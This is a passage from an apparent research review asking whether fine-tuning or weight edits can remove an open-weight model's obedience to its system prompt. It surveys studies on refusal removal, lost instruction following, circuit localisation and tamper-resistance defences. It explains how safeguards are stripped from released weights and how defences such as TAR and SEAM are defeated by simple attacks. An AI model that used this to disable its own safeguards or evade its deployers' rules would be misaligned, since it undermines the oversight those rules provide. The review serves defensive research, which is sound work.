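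*When Safety Routing Breaks* contrasts fragile refusal with sturdier abilities, which suggests that fine-tuning might weaken the system prompt's priority while leaving general instruction following intact. Almost any fine-tuning data exercises general instruction following, so it should be hard to lose. The system prompt's priority matters only when instructions conflict, which is rare in ordinary data, as are harmful requests. If frequent use protects a trained behaviour, this priority should be about as fragile as refusal, even though its internal mechanism is far more complicated. This prediction rests on the analogy with refusal, and none of the refusal experiments tested it.

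The finding that a model can recognize a violation without acting on it carries over better to system prompts, because researchers have observed it there directly. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, Gemma 4 31B complied with requests that it could identify as conflicting with its instructions. So even if a probe shows that an altered model still detects breaches of the topic rule, the retailer can't assume that the model will follow the rule.

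Refusal is most useful as a guide to rules that a model obeys by declining, such as the retailer's topic limit. Removing only refusal might weaken that limit without affecting whatever makes the model rank the system prompt above the user. A model doesn't need to refuse anything to follow rules about language, format or persona, so there is no obvious reason to expect those rules to fail too. The altered copy might fill in the customer's tax return while still writing in English and acting as a helpful shop assistant.

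## Can fine-tuning remove system prompt obedience, and does its location matter?

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident, and it could also weaken the system prompt's priority if the two behaviours are alike. To test this directly, a researcher would take a model that usually obeys its system prompt, fine-tune it on ordinary data and compare two scores before and after. The first is how often the model follows the system prompt when the user asks for something incompatible. The second is how well it follows the same instructions in a single message with no conflicting request. If only the first score fell, fine-tuning would have weakened the system prompt's priority but not the model's ability to follow instructions. Several studies cover parts of this test.

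### Better obedience on one test, worse on another

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how well chat models follow system prompts before and after further training. They based their main test on the system prompts of real custom chatbots. In one case much like the retailer's, the system prompt limits the assistant to writing sales emails. The user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote it anyway.

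The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to strengthen its obedience, using examples of good replies, pairs of better and worse replies, or both in turn. The table gives the model's scores in percent.

| Test | As released | Good replies | Preference pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic system prompts, with and without conflict | 47.3 | 50.6 | 72.0 | 66.9 |
| Distraction by examples of an unrelated task | 61.9 | 29.2 | 83.3 | 81.0 |
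| Rules that the user tries to break | 54.9 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 83.2 |
| Guarding an access code | 55.5 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 78.5 |
| Precise rules in the system prompt, no conflict | 66.2 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 83.8 |

With both kinds of training, the model improved on all five tests and overtook GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on its instruction hierarchy. A university group working from the released weights could therefore change a model's obedience a great deal.

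Training on the good replies alone, however, cut the distraction score by more than half. In that test, the conversation contains up to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, and the model must still follow its system prompt. The same training lowered the score in two other Llama chat models, from 53.6% to 35.3% and from 46.6% to 38.3%. Seven of the eight sources of training data contained only single exchanges, which may have made the models worse at following the system prompt over a long conversation.

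So training meant to strengthen system prompt obedience lowered the score for one form of it by 33 points. If a single component determined whether the system prompt takes precedence, the scores should tend to rise and fall together. But each test also depends on other skills, so the mixed pattern is only weak evidence against such a component.

### A content moderator's verdicts

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked how far a deployer's policy can override a model's own habits. Two models decided whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 social media posts. The researchers first recorded each model's verdicts without a policy. Then they put a policy in the system prompt that was either more permissive or more restrictive than those verdicts. For a permissive policy, they looked only at the items that the model had removed by default, and for a restrictive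 one only at those it had allowed. If $D$ is that set of items, the override success rate is

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{number of items in } D \text{ on which the verdict changed}}{\text{number of items in } D}$$

Finally, they trained the models with LoRA on examples labeled according to the policy and measured the rate again. The last column of the table shows what the rate would be if a model's verdicts matched the policy's labels exactly. It is calculated from the rates the paper gives for each class of content.

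| Model | Content | Policy | System prompt only | After LoRA | Exact match with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Health claims | Permissive | 69.4% | 33.1% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Health claims | Restrictive | 10.2% | 45.2% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Posts | Permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Posts | Restrictive | 48.0% | 21.3% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | Health claims | Permissive | 80.0% | 59.0% | 63% |
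| Mistral-7B | Health claims | Restrictive | 67.4% | 49.5% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | Posts | Permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | Posts | Restrictive | 58.1% | 11.6% | 16% |

LoRA raised the override success rate by as much as 35 points in some conditions and lowered it by as much as 46.5 in others. For Mistral, the rate fell in every condition. Barreto and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't reliably overcome a model's earlier habits and sometimes entrenches them. They warn that three of the four health runs, all except Llama's restrictive one, had only about a third of the planned training examples.

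The measure is a bigger problem, because it counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, including verdicts that the policy supports. The restrictive policy for posts bans slurs and insults, and under its labels inoffensive posts should be kept. Of the 127 posts that Llama had allowed by default, 99 were inoffensive. Llama removed 37 of these with the system prompt alone, and 5 after training. Of the other 28, which were offensive or hateful, it removed 24 before training and 22 after. So 32 of the 34 "successes" lost after training were inoffensive posts that the model now correctly kept.

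In all eight conditions, training moved the rate closer to what it would be if every verdict matched its label, even where that meant lowering the rate. The overall rate doesn't prove that the individual verdicts were right, but the results look more like successful training than resistance to it. Fine-tuning can evidently bring a model closer to a deployer's policy. The study doesn't test whether models put system instructions above user instructions, because no user told them to ignore the policy.

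### Short facts, short answers

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's basic ability to follow instructions. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small chat models on short answers that state new facts about biomedicine or about energy and engineering. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points. Accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a model carries out precise instructions, fell by 44.9 points. Scores fell by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the researchers graded using the probabilities the models assigned to the options.

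After training, the models' median answer on IFEval shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend in all lowercase, the trained SmolLM3-3B wrote one sentence that began with a capital. Brevity explains only part of the drop in compliance. Compliance with rules about length fell by 11 points, while compliance with rules about format or about how to begin and end fell by 55 or more.

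Other studies found similar losses. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports large drops on IFEval after many kinds of fine-tuning. In one case, Qwen3-4B's answers shrank to a third of their original length. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that language models got worse at following instructions after being trained to handle images.

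IFEval puts the rule and the task in one message, so these losses reflect a weaker ability to follow instructions and don't show whether the model still prioritizes the system prompt over the user. But a model that can't follow instructions can't obey its system prompt either. SmolLM3's IFEval accuracy fell from 71% to 9% after training on biomedical facts. Such a model would break most of a deployer's formatting rules even if it still prioritized them over the user's wishes.

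Training fewer parameters offers limited protection against forgetting. Scores on five general tests fell by an average of 13.7 points with LoRA, compared with 28.1 when all the weights were trained, but the LoRA models also learned only a third as many new facts. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) had already found that models trained with LoRA forget more the better they learn the new task. Forgetting grew with the number of trained parameters and training steps, and varying the number of parameters did not avoid it.

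Shi, Kou and Zhou protected the models better by having each original model answer general instructions, then keeping the model close to those answers while it learned the facts. The average loss fell to 2.4 points, and the models still learned roughly as many facts. When the researchers instead kept the models close to their original predictions on the factual answers, IFEval accuracy still fell by 43 points. This fits the idea that frequent use protects a trained behaviour, though the study did not test whether the models still prioritised a system prompt over a user's request.

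### Suppressed or erased?

Training a model to prefer one kind of answer can make it ignore explicit instructions to give another. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini toward one side of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options. The models soon chose the trained side by default. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the other side, including on topics left out of the training.

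By the end, Llama-3.1 followed instructions for both sides on almost none of the questions. It also usually failed to identify which option expressed the view it was supposed to take. The researchers then briefly trained it to match a given view to the option that expresses it. After a small number of updates, it could follow instructions for either side on more than 90% of new questions, although its default remained largely the same. The quick recovery suggests that the first round of training suppressed the ability rather than erasing it. Dierking and colleagues caution that the two kinds of question have similar wording, so some of the gain may come from practice on a closely related task.

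Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that activations still separated harmful from harmless requests after harmless fine-tuning had weakened refusal. This held even though fine-tuning had moved the activation at the end of a request by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The results may differ because Cao and colleagues read activations, whereas Dierking and colleagues asked the model to answer.

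Dierking's experiment tested instructions against a trained default rather than against a user's request, but system prompts have to override defaults too. If the retailer fine-tuned its model on conversations in which the assistant always answers the question, the habit of answering might become strong enough to override the topic rule, even though no training example mentioned system prompts.

### Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

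FocalLoRA strengthened obedience in its own tests by training less than 0.02% of a model's parameters. Research on factual knowledge shows why this result doesn't establish that obedience is located in those parameters.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. Given a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, the model assigned a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". When the researchers added noise to the tokens of the landmark's name, the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

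$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5. A large effect suggests that the restored layers carry the fact.

The researchers did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model assert something false, such as a wrong location. How well an edit worked was almost unrelated to the size of the tracing effect in that layer, which suggests that a fact's traced location matters little for editing it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

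These percentages should be interpreted cautiously because the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change, on average, at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain among the others. But this high success rate also strengthens the main point that an edit could change the fact almost anywhere in the network. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what other layers have added to the residual stream.

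Hase and colleagues also tested erasing a fact, strengthening it, and recovering it from noise, in addition to writing over it. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

The experiments cover short factual sentences in fairly small models, while obeying a system prompt is a different kind of task because it requires comparing two instructions. But the inference has the same flaw in both cases, since even if a small update changes obedience, updating other parameters might have worked just as well.

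### A behaviour that returned by another route

Fine-tuning can even restore a behaviour without undoing the weight edits that removed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusal, then trained the edited models further, either on a general set of example replies or by reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

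| Model | Original | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Training on examples undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, although only about one example in a thousand contained a refusal. To see whether it had also undone the edit, the researchers compared the two changes to the weights. If $E$ is the change made by the edit and $U$ the change made by the later training, the share of the edit that training reversed is

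$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U, E \rangle}{\lVert E \rVert^2}$$

where $\langle U, E \rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of the two and adds up the results. The value is 1 if training exactly cancelled the edit and 0 if it changed the weights in unrelated ways. It never exceeded 0.79%, even in SOLAR, where refusal returned completely.

Glass and colleagues infer that the models learned to bypass the edit, but did not identify how. The training may have strengthened existing pathways or built new ones. The contrast with reinforcement learning doesn't show that one training method is gentler, because the two runs used different data and settings, and the reinforcement learning run had a much sparser signal in favour of refusal.

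If obedience to a system prompt can be rerouted in the same way, knowing its location would be of limited use for checking a model. Suppose researchers had identified the heads that give the retailer's rule priority. An altered copy could keep the original weights in those heads and still answer the tax question because a change elsewhere outweighed them, so the retailer would have to test the copy's behavior.

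### Training needs no map

Someone who disables a component by hand has to know which one to target. Training doesn't require this knowledge, because for each example of behaviour it calculates how much every trainable weight affects the result and adjusts all the weights together.

A simple calculation shows why spreading a behaviour over many weights doesn't protect it from training. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model prefers declining the tax question to answering it, and let $\nabla m$ be the list of the margin's sensitivities to each weight. For a small change to the weights, of total size $\varepsilon$, the largest possible effect on the margin is approximately

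$$|\Delta m| \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla m \rVert$$

where $\lVert \nabla m \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single weight has a sensitivity of 10 and all the others have none. Then $\lVert \nabla m \rVert$ is 10. If 100 weights each have a sensitivity of 1, it is $\sqrt{100}$, which is also 10. Someone who edits by hand must find one weight in the first case and 100 in the second, but training can shift the margin equally far in both. The formula holds only for small changes. Over larger ones, backup components might slow the loss in one case more than in the other.

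Experiments on refusal also show that training can break a behaviour it doesn't target. In one test in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, avoiding the harmless training examples that most directly opposed safety lowered compliance with harmful requests from 83.0% to 54.2%, which is still far from safe. The paper concludes that the general drift from harmless fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusal, and that how strongly the examples oppose safety mainly affects the severity of the damage.

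Removing parts of a network can weaken instruction-following even when nobody has first located the neurons responsible. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) shrank Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using a general rule that did not select neurons for their role in following instructions. The model's IFEval score fell by 22.7 points to 13.7%, the same score as the pre-trained version after equal shrinking, so the removal had cancelled the gain from instruction training. This was one small model, and the loss was again in the ability to follow instructions, not in how the model ranks them.

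### What a single location would change

If a few heads carried the system prompt's priority and little else, someone could disable it with little computing power and no training data, as is already possible for refusal. No such heads are known. V-Steer, the method that Zeng and colleagues use to strengthen system prompts, selects heads separately for each prompt, but a lasting edit to the weights would need one set that works for every prompt. An easier method would also matter mainly to the first person who alters a model, because anyone can download the altered weights once they are published.

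Location probably matters more for side effects. If the priority given to system prompts shares its components with the general skill of following instructions, as Zeng's steering vector results hinted, a crude change will damage both and make the model less useful. But the damage need not be heavy, because it also depends on how the model is trained. In *InstructReplay*, the same models learned about the same number of facts in both cases, but lost an average of 28.1 points when trained one way and 2.4 when trained another.

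Side effects also determine how easily a deployer would notice a change. A retailer who tested the fact-trained models from *InstructReplay* only on multiple-choice questions would find almost nothing wrong, but would see immediately from a few written replies that the replies had shrunk to a sentence. An edit that removed only the priority of the system prompt would pass both checks, because neither includes conflicting instructions.

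## Can released weights be made to resist tampering?

A developer that wants a safeguard to survive retraining has to build it into the weights before publishing them, because whoever runs the model can leave out a separate filter. Researchers have proposed dozens of built-in defences, most of which are meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests or to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Tests of these defences show how long a trained behaviour can last when someone who has the weights tries to remove it.

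Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so defences can only make removal more laborious. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the goal is for removal to take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. The gap between the two is wide, and Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take a tamperer only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

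### Rehearsing the attack

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method from 2024, simulates harmful fine-tuning again and again during training. After each simulation it adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse after such an attack. In a simplified version of the formula given by Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, TAR minimises

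$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{refuse}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the attacked model is more likely to refuse than to comply, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low when the model handles harmless text as before. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

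TAR needs a fresh simulated attack for every update, which makes long simulations expensive. PATCHER, the method proposed in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), runs a longer attack, saves the resulting change in the weights as a vector $\delta$ and reuses it for many updates. It minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

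where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe replies. The model thus learns to be safe both as released and after someone has pushed its weights by $\delta$.

The PATCHER paper also shows why the length of the rehearsal matters. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the training signal, meaning how far the defence's adjustment is from the one that would best protect against the real attack. Suppose the rehearsal lasts $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the real attack, which uses the same data, lasts at least as long, with $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. For a small step size $\eta$,

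$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

where $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are constants that describe the two losses. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term. But the developer has to choose $T_{\text{train}}$ before release, and the tamperer chooses $T_{\text{test}}$ afterwards.

The table shows how often a small Qwen model complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on three sets of harmful data. Each figure averages the paper's results for three sets of test requests.

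| Defence | Harmful data A | Harmful data B | Harmful data C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 51% | 56% | 57% |
| Booster | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| TAR | 88% | 85% | 89% |
| PATCHER | 21% | 35% | 48% |

PATCHER did best in every column, but the paper's main claim is based on data set A alone. It says PATCHER cuts attack success by 53% to 68% compared with the next best method, which on that data set was ordinary safety training with no special protection. On data set C, PATCHER reduced compliance with one set of test requests only from 76.1% to 71.4%. TAR did worse than ordinary training throughout, but the designers of a rival method implemented the version tested here.

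### Making harmful training fail

RepNoise, also from 2024, tries to spoil the internal representations that harmful training would build on. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, a survey of 15 defences, write the objective of such methods as

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha\,R(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the model safe and useful. $L_{\text{harm}}$ measures how badly the model predicts harmful replies, and because it is subtracted, training makes those predictions worse. In RepNoise, $R$ pushes the activations for harmful replies toward random noise. This should leave little harmful capability for a tamperer to restore.

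Other methods set a trap. SEAM lets harmful training proceed but tries to make it ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient for harmful replies (the list of each weight's effect on the loss) and $g_b$ the gradient for ordinary text. A small training step against $g_h$ changes the loss on ordinary text by approximately

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\cos(g_h, g_b)$$

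SEAM trains the model to make this cosine negative. A training step toward harmful answers then raises the loss on ordinary text, so the tamperer should end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer give useful answers.

A defence can also try to slow later training. In a textbook case, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss multiplies the error along each direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. The largest curvature limits how large $\eta$ can be. If one direction has 1,000 times the curvature of another and $\eta$ is the reciprocal of the larger curvature, the error along the flatter direction takes about 700 steps to halve.

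*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecDef, which applies a related principle. SpecDef reshapes the spectrum of the weight matrices, which describes how strongly each matrix stretches different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that this slows training when nobody is working against it, but that a tamperer who knows enough about the defence can restore the speed by making the model larger, with the size growing only linearly. This limit applies to a broad class of methods that control the speed of training. Without a way to single out harmful data, such a method would also slow down the garden-tool retailer's own fine-tuning.

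### Leaving dangerous material out

The defences above start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filtered the pre-training data, without changing the training objective, so that the model never learned much about biological threats. A tamperer can't supply the missing knowledge just by making the model more willing to answer.

Casper and colleagues count filtering the training data among the more durable safeguards. They report that filtered models can resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and that the filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, though it discarded many harmless documents. But a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Results vary with the subject and the implementation. The effects of filtering out an entire field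 of science seem to last, but those of filtering for a narrow topic, or for a tendency such as refusing harmful requests, do not. One attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect.

Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, has worked less well. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, unlearning methods have tended to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and a small amount of unrelated training has brought it back.

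In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model, before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Leaving the material out therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

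This was probably a much weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so Moonshot most likely filtered only the later data, after K3 had already learned a good deal about hacking. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when the British and American AI security institutes tested it. Computer security is also hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. The 81% also does not measure how well the model would do if someone trained it on the missing material.

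### Twenty-one models under one test

Researchers have mostly tested their own defences, against attacks they chose themselves. They often report that a defence withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when outsiders tested defences, the best withstood only several hundred training steps. They know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.

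*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a well-meaning deployer might. Six train it on harmful data, and one alters its activations while it runs. The main measure is the StrongREJECT score, a 0-to-1 rating of how fully and convincingly a reply complies with a harmful request.

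For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers searched for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some tampered models looked dangerous but had lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B's score, for instance, fell from 59% to 18%.

In every one of the 21 models, the worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74. The table ranks some of them from most to least harmful.

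| Model | Worst case | Average over malicious tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, pre-trained only | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, after chat training | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.76 | not given |

The CRL defence trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless content apart. It made almost no difference to malicious tampering, but it lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Chat training seemed to make Qwen models slightly more resistant and Llama models slightly less so. In a smaller test, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

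TAR had the clearest benefit, but the defended Llama model scored only about 0.18 on the exam before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the original. About 8 points of that 27-point drop came from answers that didn't follow the required format. The StrongREJECT score also depends on the quality of a reply, so TAR's lower harmfulness may partly reflect a less capable model.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing among ten options. Tampering still raised those models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

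Some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attack. When the researchers tuned Booster for that attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the pre-trained Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every version of the two defences they tuned. How well a defence appears to work therefore depends heavily on how strong an attack it is tested against.

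### Attackers who do something else

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and put each through a long run of harmful training. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, though this count includes increases as small as 0.022. Under the most aggressive training, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528.

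The exception was a defence called VAA, which kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout but had already lowered the model's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425. With VAA, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the end, while its general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, leaving the tamperer with a badly damaged model. The study ran each combination only once. It didn't test RepNoise, but an earlier re-evaluation, which Zloczower and colleagues cite, found that small changes to the original tests overturned the conclusions about both RepNoise and TAR.

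Kuo and colleagues re-evaluated TAR and SEAM in May 2026 using simple attacks that the defences' designers had not tested. They report that the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. SEAM did worse than TAR, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering 73% to 96% of harmful requests. The TAR results are less clear because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same test. A request counted as answered if any of many attempts succeeded, so a tamperer with a single attempt would usually succeed less often. Adding a training objective against these attacks lowered their success by 10% to 20%.

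Kuo and colleagues say the result occurs because both defences suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them. A defence against harmful fine-tuning may leave open other ways to get at that knowledge.

### Nothing fixed to withhold

None of the 15 defences surveyed by Zloczower and colleagues protects obedience to the system prompt. The safety part of each defence's objective is refusal of harmful requests. TamperBench doesn't measure system prompt obedience, although it includes IFEval, an instruction-following test, as an optional measure of ability.

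Filtering is the least suitable method to adapt. It keeps a model from learning certain things, but here the model has to learn to obey the system prompt. The developer can't predict the retailer's rule about garden tools, which arrives in the system prompt long after training. There is also no body of text teaching disobedience to leave out, since helping with a tax return is good behaviour in most other conversations.

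The same fact makes a trap like SEAM's hard to set, because the trap depends on unwanted training and ordinary training pushing the weights in opposite directions. Suppose two training examples have the same question about tax and the same helpful answer, but the system prompt sets up a tax adviser in one and the retailer's assistant in the other. Training on the first teaches the model a useful skill, while training on the second teaches it to disobey its system prompt, yet both would probably push most of the weights in much the same direction. A trap set off by the second example would probably be set off by the first too, so it would also affect deployers who wanted to build a tax adviser.

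Rehearsal is easier to adapt, at least in principle. A developer could replace $L_{\text{refuse}}$ in TAR's objective with a loss that is low when the attacked model follows its system prompt over the user. The examples would have to cover many kinds of rules, not only those that call for a refusal. The developer would also have to decide which kinds of training to rehearse against. If ordinary fine-tuning can weaken obedience by accident, as it does refusal, the rehearsals should include it. But the defence must still let the model learn new tasks, because one of the main reasons deployers want open weights is to adapt the model to their own products. Models protected with PATCHER can reportedly still learn useful tasks, which suggests that a defence can protect refusal without blocking this learning.

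The threat also differs, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can simply change the system prompt and doesn't need to stop the model from following it. The retailer is more at risk from a copy that someone else has altered, or from its own fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times before anyone deploys them.

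Much of that modification is well-meant, so a defence that only withstood accidental damage could still be useful. That goal also seems more realistic, since CRL helped modestly after harmless fine-tuning and Booster worked against the weakened attack in Qwen3-8B. Both results concern refusal, though, so a defence of obedience to the system prompt would need its own tests with conflicting instructions.

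### Could training spread obedience out?

A developer might also try to spread obedience over so many components that nobody could cut it out by hand. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, shows that training can do the reverse and concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. The method treats a model as a graph in which an edge runs from each component that writes to the residual stream to each later component that reads from it. GPT-2 small has 2,041 such edges and Qwen3-4B has 43,993. The input to a component $r$ is then

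$$x_r = \sum_{w} \big[z_{wr}\,a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\,\tilde a_w\big]$$

where $a_w$ is what an earlier component $w$ contributes on the actual prompt, and $\tilde a_w$ is what it contributes on a matched prompt with a different correct answer. An edge is intact if $z_{wr} = 1$ and cut if $z_{wr} = 0$. A circuit is a set of edges that is enough to produce the behaviour when all the others are cut.

Each round of the method cuts the edges that seem to matter least, then trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's predictions through the remaining edges. If accuracy drops by more than 5 percentage points, or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

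Senthil Kumar tested this on four simple tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one the best standard search found in the original model, by an average factor of 8.1. Repeating the procedure without changing any weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so the reduction came mostly from the training. On the task of naming Mary as the person John gave a drink to, GPT-2 small needed 24 attention heads after condensation, down from 61. The condensed circuit kept the three main heads but dropped three of the eight backup heads.

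Removing the condensed circuit lowered accuracy on this task from 99% to 52%, about the level of guessing, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. Condensing one behaviour left the other three as spread out as before. Training can therefore change how localized a behaviour is, and a map of a model's circuits may be out of date after someone fine-tunes the model.

The evidence that training can also spread a behaviour out is thinner. One common measure is the participation ratio, which estimates how many edges effectively share the work. If $s_i$ is the importance of edge $i$,

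$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |s_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The ratio is 100 when 100 edges are equally important and 1 when a single edge does everything. Senthil Kumar cites a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning spread importance over more edges. In Senthil Kumar's own experiments, ordinary supervised fine-tuning concentrated importance in fewer edges, lowering the ratio to about three quarters of its original value. To spread system prompt control across more of the model, a developer could train the model to keep following its system prompt while random groups of heads are switched off.

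Spreading obedience through the model would make it harder to remove by hand, but it wouldn't stop fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on knowing where a behaviour is. The spread might not last either, because further training can concentrate a behaviour again, as happens in condensation.

Spreading obedience out would also make it harder to check. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test every one, while a circuit of 400 edges has $2^{400}$. If the circuit for obedience were small, the retailer could at least inspect the relevant parts of an altered copy, although the copy might still disobey by a route that bypasses them. All of this assumes that condensation works on obedience. The four tasks in Senthil Kumar's study each have a single correct next token, but a rule like the retailer's has to shape a whole reply to an unanticipated question.

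## What can a deployer of an open-weight model rely on?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can rewrite or delete its system prompt. Weakening the model's obedience to that prompt therefore does damage mainly when one party alters the weights and another writes the prompt. The prompt's author then relies on the model to give the prompt a priority that it no longer has.

### Who altered the weights, and who wrote the prompt

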